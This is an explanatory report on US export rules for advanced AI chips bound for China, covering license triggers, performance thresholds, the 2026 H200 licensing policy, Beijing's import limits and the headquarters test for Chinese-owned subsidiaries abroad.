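# US export rules on selling AI chips to China: what counts as a sale, and how ownership and rental arrangements get around it

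## What the law regulates, and why "direct sale" is not a legal term

A supplier needs a US government license to send advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, or to a company elsewhere if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Since November 2026, it may also need one to equip a third-country data center that rents computing power to Chinese companies. In public debate, people tend to treat all of this as "selling chips to China", and they use "direct sale" to mean that a Chinese company buys the chips and owns them. The regulations contain no such category. They require a license for some transactions in which nothing is sold, but not for every sale.

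The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies them on the grounds that AI models trained on such chips can improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the models to overtake the United States and its allies militarily. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, adds cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation to these concerns.

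### The regulations and their reach

The chip rules are a small part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), through which BIS controls trade in commercial goods, software and technology, especially those with military uses. According to BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever in the world it is. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, and some that are the "direct product" of US technology or software.

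The direct product rule matters for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading designs. A chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data center without entering the United States and still fall under the EAR. BIS rewrote much of the chip regime in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced computing, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

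Most goods subject to the EAR can go to most places without the supplier applying to BIS. A supplier has to apply for a license, which is BIS's authorization for a particular transaction, only where a separate provision of the EAR requires one. The regulations also contain "License Exceptions", standing permissions that a supplier may use without applying if it meets the stated conditions.

A direct sale to China that requires a license can still be lawful, because BIS may grant the license. BIS reviews applications under a published policy, which may be a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval or case-by-case review. Since January 2026, for example, it has reviewed applications to ship Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case.

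### The three regulated acts

The EAR attach license requirements to three acts: export, reexport and transfer (in-country).

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. Goods that only pass through one country on the way to another count as exported to the final destination, so a supplier who routes a crate through Singapore to Shenzhen has exported it to China. Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another is a reexport. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines a transfer (in-country) as a change in an item's end user or end use within the same foreign country.

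None of the definitions mentions a price, a contract or a buyer. A company exports a server when it gives it to a foreign university, lends it for a foreign trade fair, or ships it to a foreign branch that it wholly owns. *Intra Company Transfer* (2009), published by ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, explains that a multinational firm can need export licenses to supply its foreign subsidiaries, reexport licenses to move goods among subsidiaries in different countries, and further authorization to pass goods between two subsidiaries in the same country.

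BIS enforces the rules on that basis. In February 2026, the Californian equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean affiliate agreed to pay about $252 million, the statutory maximum, to settle a case over unlicensed shipments to a Chinese company on BIS's list of restricted parties, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Applied Materials had sent chip-making machines worth about $126 million to the affiliate for assembly before they went to China, but this did not remove the need for a license.

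A transfer (in-country) can happen even when the hardware doesn't move or change owners. Suppose a data center in Thailand runs its servers for a local hospital group, then switches them to a use that the EAR restrict. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS now expressly treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited end use as a transfer that needs authorization. Whoever holds the hardware must get this authorization, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

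Conversely, chips can be sold without moving or changing use. A Chinese company might buy a rack of servers in a Virginia data center and leave it there. It would then own the chips, but none would have left the United States. The definition of export covers a change of ownership only for spacecraft, so BIS evidently knows how to regulate ownership but has not done so for chips. A similar gap exists abroad. If one company sells servers to another and immediately leases them back, it may keep running the same work for the same customers, so neither the end user nor the end use has clearly changed.

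A seller can still violate the EAR without exporting anything. BIS's *Part 732* summarizes the regulations' ten general prohibitions, one of which forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A dealer who knowingly sells smuggled chips to a local buyer could be liable under that rule.

### Which chips the rules cover

BIS sorts sensitive goods by Export Control Classification Number, a code on its Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090, and computers and servers that contain them fall mainly under 4A090. Related entries cover other products that contain these chips. Here, "controlled chips" refers to all of these products.

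The main measure of a chip for this purpose is its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation).

A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers usually count it as two operations, which explains the factor of two. The bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. Chips generally work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets that advantage.

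Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The calculation excludes the doubled speeds Nvidia also advertises, which depend on skipping zeros in the data. The National Law Review (2026) gives a TPP of about 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200, roughly 2.3 times the H100's. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because Nvidia improved its memory but not its peak arithmetic speed.

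A TPP of 4,800 or more is enough on its own to bring a data center chip under 3A090. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. With only this threshold, a designer could split one powerful chip into several smaller ones, each under the limit, and wire them together. BIS therefore added a second measure in 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists the thresholds, which also cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92, and a second tier of chips with intermediate values of both.

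TPP describes one chip. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum over a group of chips, and the newest rules use it to measure data center capacity. A standard server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656.

### Arms-embargoed countries and the meaning of knowledge

The chip rules usually refer to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, rather than to China by name. The list has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran, and under US export controls China includes Hong Kong. Companies headquartered in any of these places formally face the same chip rules, but China is the only one with a large AI industry and is plainly the main target.

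Some license requirements apply only if the supplier has "knowledge" of a fact, such as how a customer will use the chips. The EAR define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability that the fact is true, and BIS may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. A supplier who sees warning signs and chooses not to ask about them can therefore have knowledge in the legal sense. License requirements that depend purely on the country of destination have no such condition, so a supplier who ships a controlled chip to Shanghai needs a license whatever it believes about the customer's plans.

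### Four questions in place of one

BIS tells exporters to establish five facts about any transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The list does not include whether the recipient pays for the item.

Four questions cover the most important rules for controlled chips. A yes to any one of them can trigger a license requirement.

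| Question | An arrangement that needs a license on this ground | Who buys the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip going to a restricted destination? | A US company ships H100 servers to its own office in Shanghai | Nobody |
| Does the recipient, or its ultimate parent, have its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau? | A supplier delivers B200 servers in Tokyo to the Japanese subsidiary of a Beijing company | A Japanese company |
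| Does a party appear on a restricted-party list? | A distributor ships chips too weak to count as controlled chips to a company on the Entity List | The listed company |
| Will the chip serve a restricted use or user? | A supplier equips a Norwegian data center, knowing that it will rent more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to a Chinese company | The Norwegian operator |

The restrictions apply to more countries than China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), they cover countries from three of the EAR's country groups (D:1, D:4 and D:5) and, since November 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. In those five countries, recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. The United Arab Emirates has its own requirement, with an exception for preapproved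 parties.

The headquarters test, in force since November 2023, applies to all foreign destinations, according to BIS guidance cited in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). Controlled chips can ordinarily go to Japan, a close ally, without a license, but sending them to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Tokyo requires one.

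BIS's Entity List names companies, institutions and people to whom exports require a license, which BIS usually refuses. For most of them, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, even ordinary items. So a listed company can face restrictions on chips that an unlisted Chinese competitor can import freely.

Restrictions on use and user are the hardest to apply, because they may depend on who the customer's own customers are and what they do, which may change after delivery. The older rules were weakest on rented computing power. A company that rents it receives no chip, so BIS for years treated the rental itself as outside the EAR. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring a license for the hardware that makes the rental possible.

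An ordinary direct sale, in which a US supplier sells H100s to a Beijing company and delivers them to Beijing, needs a license on two grounds: the destination and the buyer's headquarters. Because both grounds apply, the term "direct sale" seems more precise than it is. If the Beijing company takes delivery in Tokyo, the sale still needs a license because of the buyer's headquarters, but not because of the destination. If a Japanese-owned data center buys the chips instead and rents them to the Beijing company, neither ground applies, and whether a license is needed depends on how much computing power the tenant uses and what the supplier knew.

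The buyer's identity still matters. One provision of the EAR requires a license for exports of controlled chips "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and BIS maintains that these words cover a Chinese company that pays for chips someone else receives. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about such past arrangements contestable. Even on BIS's reading, the regulated act is the export, reexport or transfer of the chips, not the purchase, which helps determine for whom that act was done.

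## Licensed sales to buyers inside China

From October 2022 until January 2026, BIS reviewed license applications for exports of controlled chips to China under a presumption of denial, so suppliers could expect a refusal. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received a 25 percent payment. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, put much of this into regulation. Suppliers still need a license, but for some chips BIS and the other reviewing agencies now judge each application on its facts, and they can refuse it.

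### Which chips qualify

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is less than 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). DRAM is the memory that holds a model and its data while the chip works on them, and bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between that memory and the chip. TPP does not reflect memory speed, which can matter as much as arithmetic because a chip generating text with a large language model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. BIS counts memory outside the chip's package as well as inside it, so a designer cannot get under the limit by moving memory out of the package.

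The table applies both limits to three chips, using their manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Review of an export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

AMD's MI325X falls below the TPP limit by less than half a percent. BIS names it and the H200 as examples of qualifying chips, and probably set the limit with the MI325X in mind. The B200 fails both tests. It belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200's generation, Hopper. Nvidia asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the Trump administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

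### What an applicant must show

Besides staying below the limits, the applicant must supply nine certifications or commit to providing them before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies. The law firm Covington (2026) sets out the certifications in plain terms.

Some of the certifications protect American buyers. The applicant must show that the exports will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, including models it isn't sending to China. It must also show that they will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for US users.

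For each model, the aggregate TPP exported to China and Macau is capped at 50 percent of the aggregate TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the model's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to US customers, it could export up to 500,000. A chip made only for the Chinese market would have no US sales, so its cap would be zero. It is unclear whether the cap applies to each license or to all of them together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to aggregate shipments of the product to China, which suggests a single total. Covington, however, describes the cap as applying to chips exported under the license, which would allow several licenses together to exceed half of US volume.

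The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, and that no company on the Entity List is a party to the deal. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers. Much of this information has to come from the buyer, although BIS says it will routinely check the relevant parts.

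Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, no company from a D:5 country or Macau may control it, and it may earn nothing from the deal except its testing fee. It checks that the chips perform as the application describes, and it can test a sample it selects from each batch instead of every chip.

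### The route through the United States and the 25 percent tariff

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. If Nvidia applied to ship an H200 to a Beijing customer from Taiwan or Singapore instead, BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. That presumption also still applies to supplying Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, which affects ByteDance and Alibaba because they have sought chips for data centers abroad.

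The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so a chip for a Chinese buyer has to cross the Pacific to the United States for testing and then cross it again. BIS presents US testing as a way to verify what is being exported. Bringing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a tariff. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips when the imports do not help build up the US technology supply chain. The tariff uses performance limits similar but not identical to those in the BIS rule. Covington infers that foreign-made chips entering for the required tests would have to pay it. The tariff would apply to the whole shipment even if the laboratory examines only a sample, because the whole shipment must enter the country.

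An import tariff also avoids a legal obstacle. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, forbids fees for considering license applications. Charging Nvidia 25 percent for permission to export would have invited a challenge on both grounds. A tariff raises the money when the chips enter the United States. It differs from the share of revenue that Trump announced because customs duty depends on the value of the goods at import. A chip declared at $20,000 would incur $5,000 in duty even if the Chinese customer paid more for it.

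### Conditions on renting the chips onward

A licensed buyer in China owns its chips but is restricted in whom it may rent them to. The exporter must confirm that nobody on the Entity List and no military or military-intelligence user will get remote access to them. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other named countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

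If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its rental customers may transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed in the license, unless BIS authorizes it. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The buyer and its rental customers also may not give restricted parties remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

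So even a licensed sale to a named Chinese buyer, the most open form of direct sale, depends partly on what the buyer rents out and to whom. BIS could regulate these buyers' rentals, although it did not yet regulate rentals elsewhere, because the supplier needed a license for the hardware and BIS can attach conditions to a license. A Japanese-owned data center that bought the same chips without a license had no comparable duty to disclose its Chinese tenants. BIS did not move to close that gap for large rentals until November.

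The disclosure condition looks hard to apply to a big cloud provider such as Alibaba, which rents computing power to a large and changing set of customers, most of them Chinese. The rule requires a list of intended users with the application but has no procedure for updating it. BIS could add one to an individual license.

Chinese companies were also able to comment on the conditions. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told congressional investigators that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, sent him draft conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, then presented the companies' edits on a call with US agencies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). It is unclear whether BIS accepted any of them. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer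 says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's reply that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with license applicants, and that the final conditions protected national security. Applicants do need to know whether customers can meet a condition, but these customers were also the companies whose behavior the conditions were meant to restrain.

### Licenses granted

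The fullest figures come from licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on November 19, 2026, using a power under the Export Control Reform Act. In the records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, suppliers had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26 percent (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The committee's announcement does not give the number of refusals, and some applications may have been pending or withdrawn.

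Many of the approvals were for 75,000 chips each. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists 75,000 H200s each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD was cleared to supply similar numbers to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The ride-hailing company DiDi received approval for 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips. The records listed all these orders as "not shipped".

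The identity of the buyers has caused as much argument as the volume. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, about 31 percent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called their share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. However, the January rule does not bar licenses for companies on the Pentagon's list, which is separate from the Entity List. Some buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Bloomberg Law reporting cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The rule does exclude "military end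 users," so BIS must have concluded that these companies did not meet its definition of the term.

Less familiar companies raise a more basic doubt about the screening. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that one approved buyer, New Matrix, gave an address in an industrial park near Beijing where The New York Times found an empty building. Corporate records connected its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. Teter confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use New Matrix and another firm, Maginfra, as go-betweens for H200 sales. When investigators raised reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. The January rule is based on the assumption that it does, since nearly all of its conditions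 on users and renters distinguish between Chinese organizations.

BIS may also have rushed its H200 approvals. Kessler pressed staff to speed them up, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### Deliveries and Beijing's own limits

Far fewer chips have reached Chinese data centers than BIS approved, largely because the Chinese government restricts the imports. In January 2026, as BIS was preparing to publish its rule, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they would approve H200 imports only in special cases such as university research. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

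Beijing loosened its restrictions over the summer. Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training models, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to reporting by The Information cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Hong Kong was the obvious place to put those chips but lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's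 *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Another source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips waiting there had already cleared those controls and needed only Beijing's approval.

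Nvidia's reported sales seem too low for a stockpile of that size. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2 percent of its revenue. In late October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. At the earlier price, about $37,500 per chip including the rest of the server, $2.4 billion would buy only about 64,000 chips. This is much closer to the tens of thousands that reportedly entered the mainland than to 600,000. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters or may not yet count the stored chips as sold, or the estimate of the stockpile may be too high.

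Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on November 17 that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, resigned on November 12 but returned on November 23, so the halt may not last.

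### The case for these sales and the case against

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang argues that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. A complete ban, he says, would hand the Chinese market to domestic suppliers such as Huawei and help them become stronger competitors elsewhere. Kessler has also defended controlled H200 sales as good for the American technology industry. The January rule follows this reasoning fairly closely. It keeps the newest chips out of China, puts US orders first and limits Chinese volume to half of American volume.

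Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the idea that sales will make China dependent. He argues that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and that this will take many years. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes him as saying that selling China chips in the meantime would give it "a big boost". Amodei and Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, both have commercial interests at stake, since Nvidia wants the Chinese market and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers. Other critics fear that the chips will help China's military. Khaleej Times, citing Reuters, reports that in October a Chinese university with close military links obtained H200s even though the United States had blacklisted it. If those chips entered China under a license, the license conditions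 failed.

The disagreement is largely about whether American chips would displace Chinese ones. Chinese companies want Nvidia's products. They pay high unofficial prices for the H200, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules. That supports Huang's claim that Nvidia could take business from Huawei if it were free to sell. But Beijing decides how much Nvidia may sell, and has used import limits to prevent the dependence on American chips that his argument relies on. It can admit H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and steer inference toward domestic processors to reserve a large market for its own manufacturers.

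The evidence so far supports Amodei on this point, although Beijing's rationing of chip imports has kept the boost he warns about small. The rationing also gives Chinese companies a reason to look for chips abroad, because chips in a Malaysian or Japanese data center do not need a Chinese import license.

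## Sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China

A Chinese company that wants chips abroad can rent them in someone else's data center or own them through a foreign subsidiary. For example, a Beijing company might set up a firm in Malaysia that buys servers and installs them in a local data center. Engineers in Beijing can then use the servers over the internet. Because the chips never enter China, the US license requirement for shipments to China does not apply. BIS wrote the headquarters test to cover such purchases, but between May 2025 and May 2026 many suppliers were unsure whether the test still applied to the most powerful chips.

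### The test as BIS wrote it in 2023

When BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, it controlled them mainly by destination, which left the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies largely free to buy them. BIS added the headquarters test in a rule published in October 2023, which took effect on November 17 as section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. From then on, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau could not avoid the license requirement by incorporating the buyer or keeping the servers elsewhere.

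The test covered two tiers of chips. The most powerful, including the H100, H200 and B200, fall under paragraph "a" of entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, and an intermediate tier falls under paragraph "b". The test also covered servers and other products that contain chips from either tier.

Section 744.23, in the part of the EAR on restricted uses and users, applies only if the supplier has knowledge of the relevant facts. Under the 2023 text, a supplier did not violate the section by selling to a Malaysian customer with a Chinese parent if it had no reason to suspect the Chinese ownership.

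Section 742.6 contained the license requirements that depended on the destination country. In 2024 these covered Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which did not include Malaysia, so a Malaysian-owned company could ordinarily buy H100s without a license. A sale to Tencent's Malaysian subsidiary required one solely because of section 744.23(a)(3).

### How the requirement moved, and how the doubt arose

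In January 2025, BIS issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which required a license to send the most powerful chips almost anywhere in the world. BIS therefore no longer needed a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers of those chips. As Crowell & Moring explain, BIS moved the paragraph "a" chips from section 744.23(a) to the new worldwide requirement in section 742.6 and left the paragraph "b" chips in section 744.23(a).

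The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A press release cannot amend a regulation, so the rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

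A supplier that received an order for Blackwell servers from the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company in the summer of 2025 could have concluded that it was free to ship. The country requirements that predated the AI Diffusion Rule did not cover Malaysia, and Section 744.23(a)(3) no longer covered chips as powerful as Blackwell. Section 742.6 did require a license, but only through a paragraph that came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had just announced it would not enforce.

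It could also have concluded that the headquarters test still applied. The test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, which had only moved it to a different place in the regulations. If BIS meant to suspend only the new parts of the rule, the test remained in force.

Under the first reading, the Malaysian subsidiary would still have needed a license for an intermediate chip but not for a Blackwell, because the paragraph "b" chips had never moved. BIS is very unlikely to have wanted that. But a supplier reading the text and the press release would have found no exception for Chinese-owned buyers, and the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticizes BIS for dropping a working rule before it had a replacement.

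In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. On May 12, 2026, the GAO decided that it was. On that view, the non-enforcement policy had no formal effect, and everyone abroad, Chinese-owned or not, needed a license for the most powerful chips. But the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, and *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) concludes that the decision had little practical impact and mostly added to the confusion.

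The table shows how the position changed for two buyers of the most powerful chips in Malaysia.

| Period | Malaysian-owned company | Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2023 to January 2025 | No license ordinarily needed | License needed under section 744.23(a)(3) |
| January to May 2025 | New requirement in section 742.6, with compliance due on May 15 | Requirement moved to section 742.6 |
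| May 13, 2025 to May 30, 2026 | Requirement on the books, but BIS does not enforce it | Unclear to many suppliers; BIS later says a license was needed |
| May 31 to November 18, 2026 | Requirement on the books, but BIS does not enforce it | BIS confirms that a license is needed |
| Since November 19, 2026 | License needed because of the country | License needed because of the country and the parent's headquarters |

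### The guidance of May 2026

In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, published on May 31, 2026, BIS responded to recent questions about whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips. It wrote that "the answer is yes". The requirement continued to apply through section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the worldwide paragraph. BIS reasoned that because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, the paragraph still covered chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and the non-enforcement policy suspended it only for other chips.

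BIS thus enforced one paragraph of the regulations against some buyers and not others, although the paragraph did not distinguish between them for enforcement. When BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it wrote that the rule had "never been enforced". Yet for more than a year, its legal basis for stopping a Blackwell sale to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia had been a paragraph that the rule created. Both can be true only if BIS was enforcing the old requirement and the AI Diffusion Rule had just changed where it appeared in the regulations.

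There is good evidence that, even before May 2026, the administration believed sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China needed licenses. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) kept BIS's presumption of denial for these companies, which would make little sense if sales to them didn't need licenses. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) also quotes the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as telling large Chinese technology companies that wanted to build a data center in Malaysia that "you cannot buy H200s to do that."

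Neither statement fully settled the legal question. The presumption of denial also covered Chinese-owned companies in countries such as Saudi Arabia, where the older country-based requirements already applied, so a supplier could have read the January rule as referring only to those companies. But after January 2026, a supplier would have had trouble arguing that it was unaware of the government's view.

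Sales between May 2025 and January 2026 are harder to judge. BIS's claim that nothing had changed is weakest for suppliers that didn't know who owned their customer, because the 2023 version of the test required knowledge. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, warns that BIS could now pursue sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad on a strict liability basis, without having to prove that the supplier knew about the Chinese parent. A supplier that made an honest mistake about a customer's ownership in late 2025 would probably have been safe under the original test but might not be under the relocated one.

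BIS clarified the guidance within three weeks, after someone asked whether it covered only products classified under 3A090 and 4A090 or also products listed elsewhere that contain the same chips. For example, a server with strong encryption can fall under 5A002, the entry for encryption products, instead of the entry for computers. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), dated June 17, BIS confirmed that the guidance covered these products too, so a supplier could not avoid the headquarters test just because its server also encrypted data.

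### How many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought

Nvidia says the episode did not affect it. One of its officials told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already informed the company by formal letter that it needed a license for such sales, according to Financial Express. BIS can use this kind of letter, which exporters call an "is informed" letter, to require a license from an individual company even if the general rules do not. If the letter covered all Chinese-owned companies abroad, Nvidia could not lawfully have sold them Blackwell chips without a license under any reading of the press release.

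Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who later criticized the H200 approvals, gave a different account on social media the day the guidance appeared. He wrote that BIS's non-enforcement policy had allowed Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries to buy Blackwell chips without a license, and that they had been doing so, "very likely at scale", which he called "a HUGE problem".

Both accounts can be true. An "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it, and much of Nvidia's hardware reaches data centers in servers that other companies build and sell. Nvidia could have refused every direct order from a Chinese subsidiary while a server maker or distributor without a letter accepted one. AMD, which faced the same question about its MI350X chips, did not immediately respond to Reuters. However, McGuire said "very likely," which suggests he was inferring the purchases from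 the gap in enforcement, not reporting sales he could document.

The only published estimate is "hundreds of thousands" of chips, and it is less well supported than its appearance in several outlets suggests. Financial Express attributes it to CNBC, and Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) attributes it to the South China Morning Post, but both articles cite a single source, apparently the same unnamed person in the semiconductor industry. Officials have given no figure. The estimate isn't broken down by chip, seller, buyer or country, so nobody can check it against company accounts or trade data.

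If the estimate is right and the 200,000 chips at its low end were all B200s, they would equal about 455,000 H100s by TPP. That is more than a third of the computing power in all the large clusters that Chinese companies rented abroad in November 2026, which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates was equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

Tom's Hardware suggests that purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries could explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia during a crackdown on smuggling in 2025. They could explain part of the rise, but companies without Chinese parents were also building data centers there to rent computing power to Chinese customers. Import statistics don't show who ultimately owns or uses the chips.

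Evidence from Chinese AI models also doesn't show how their developers got the chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of the AI developer OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. ChinaTalk infers that the developers rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones, but the signs would be the same if a subsidiary had bought them during the year of uncertainty. Chinese developers therefore probably had access to Blackwell chips, but no public evidence shows that they got many through this gap.

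### What the guidance left alone

BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips they had already installed. The EAR prohibits knowingly using or servicing illegally exported items, as well as selling them. Without BIS's assurance, a technician who had read the guidance could have been at risk for repairing servers that a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia had bought without a required license.

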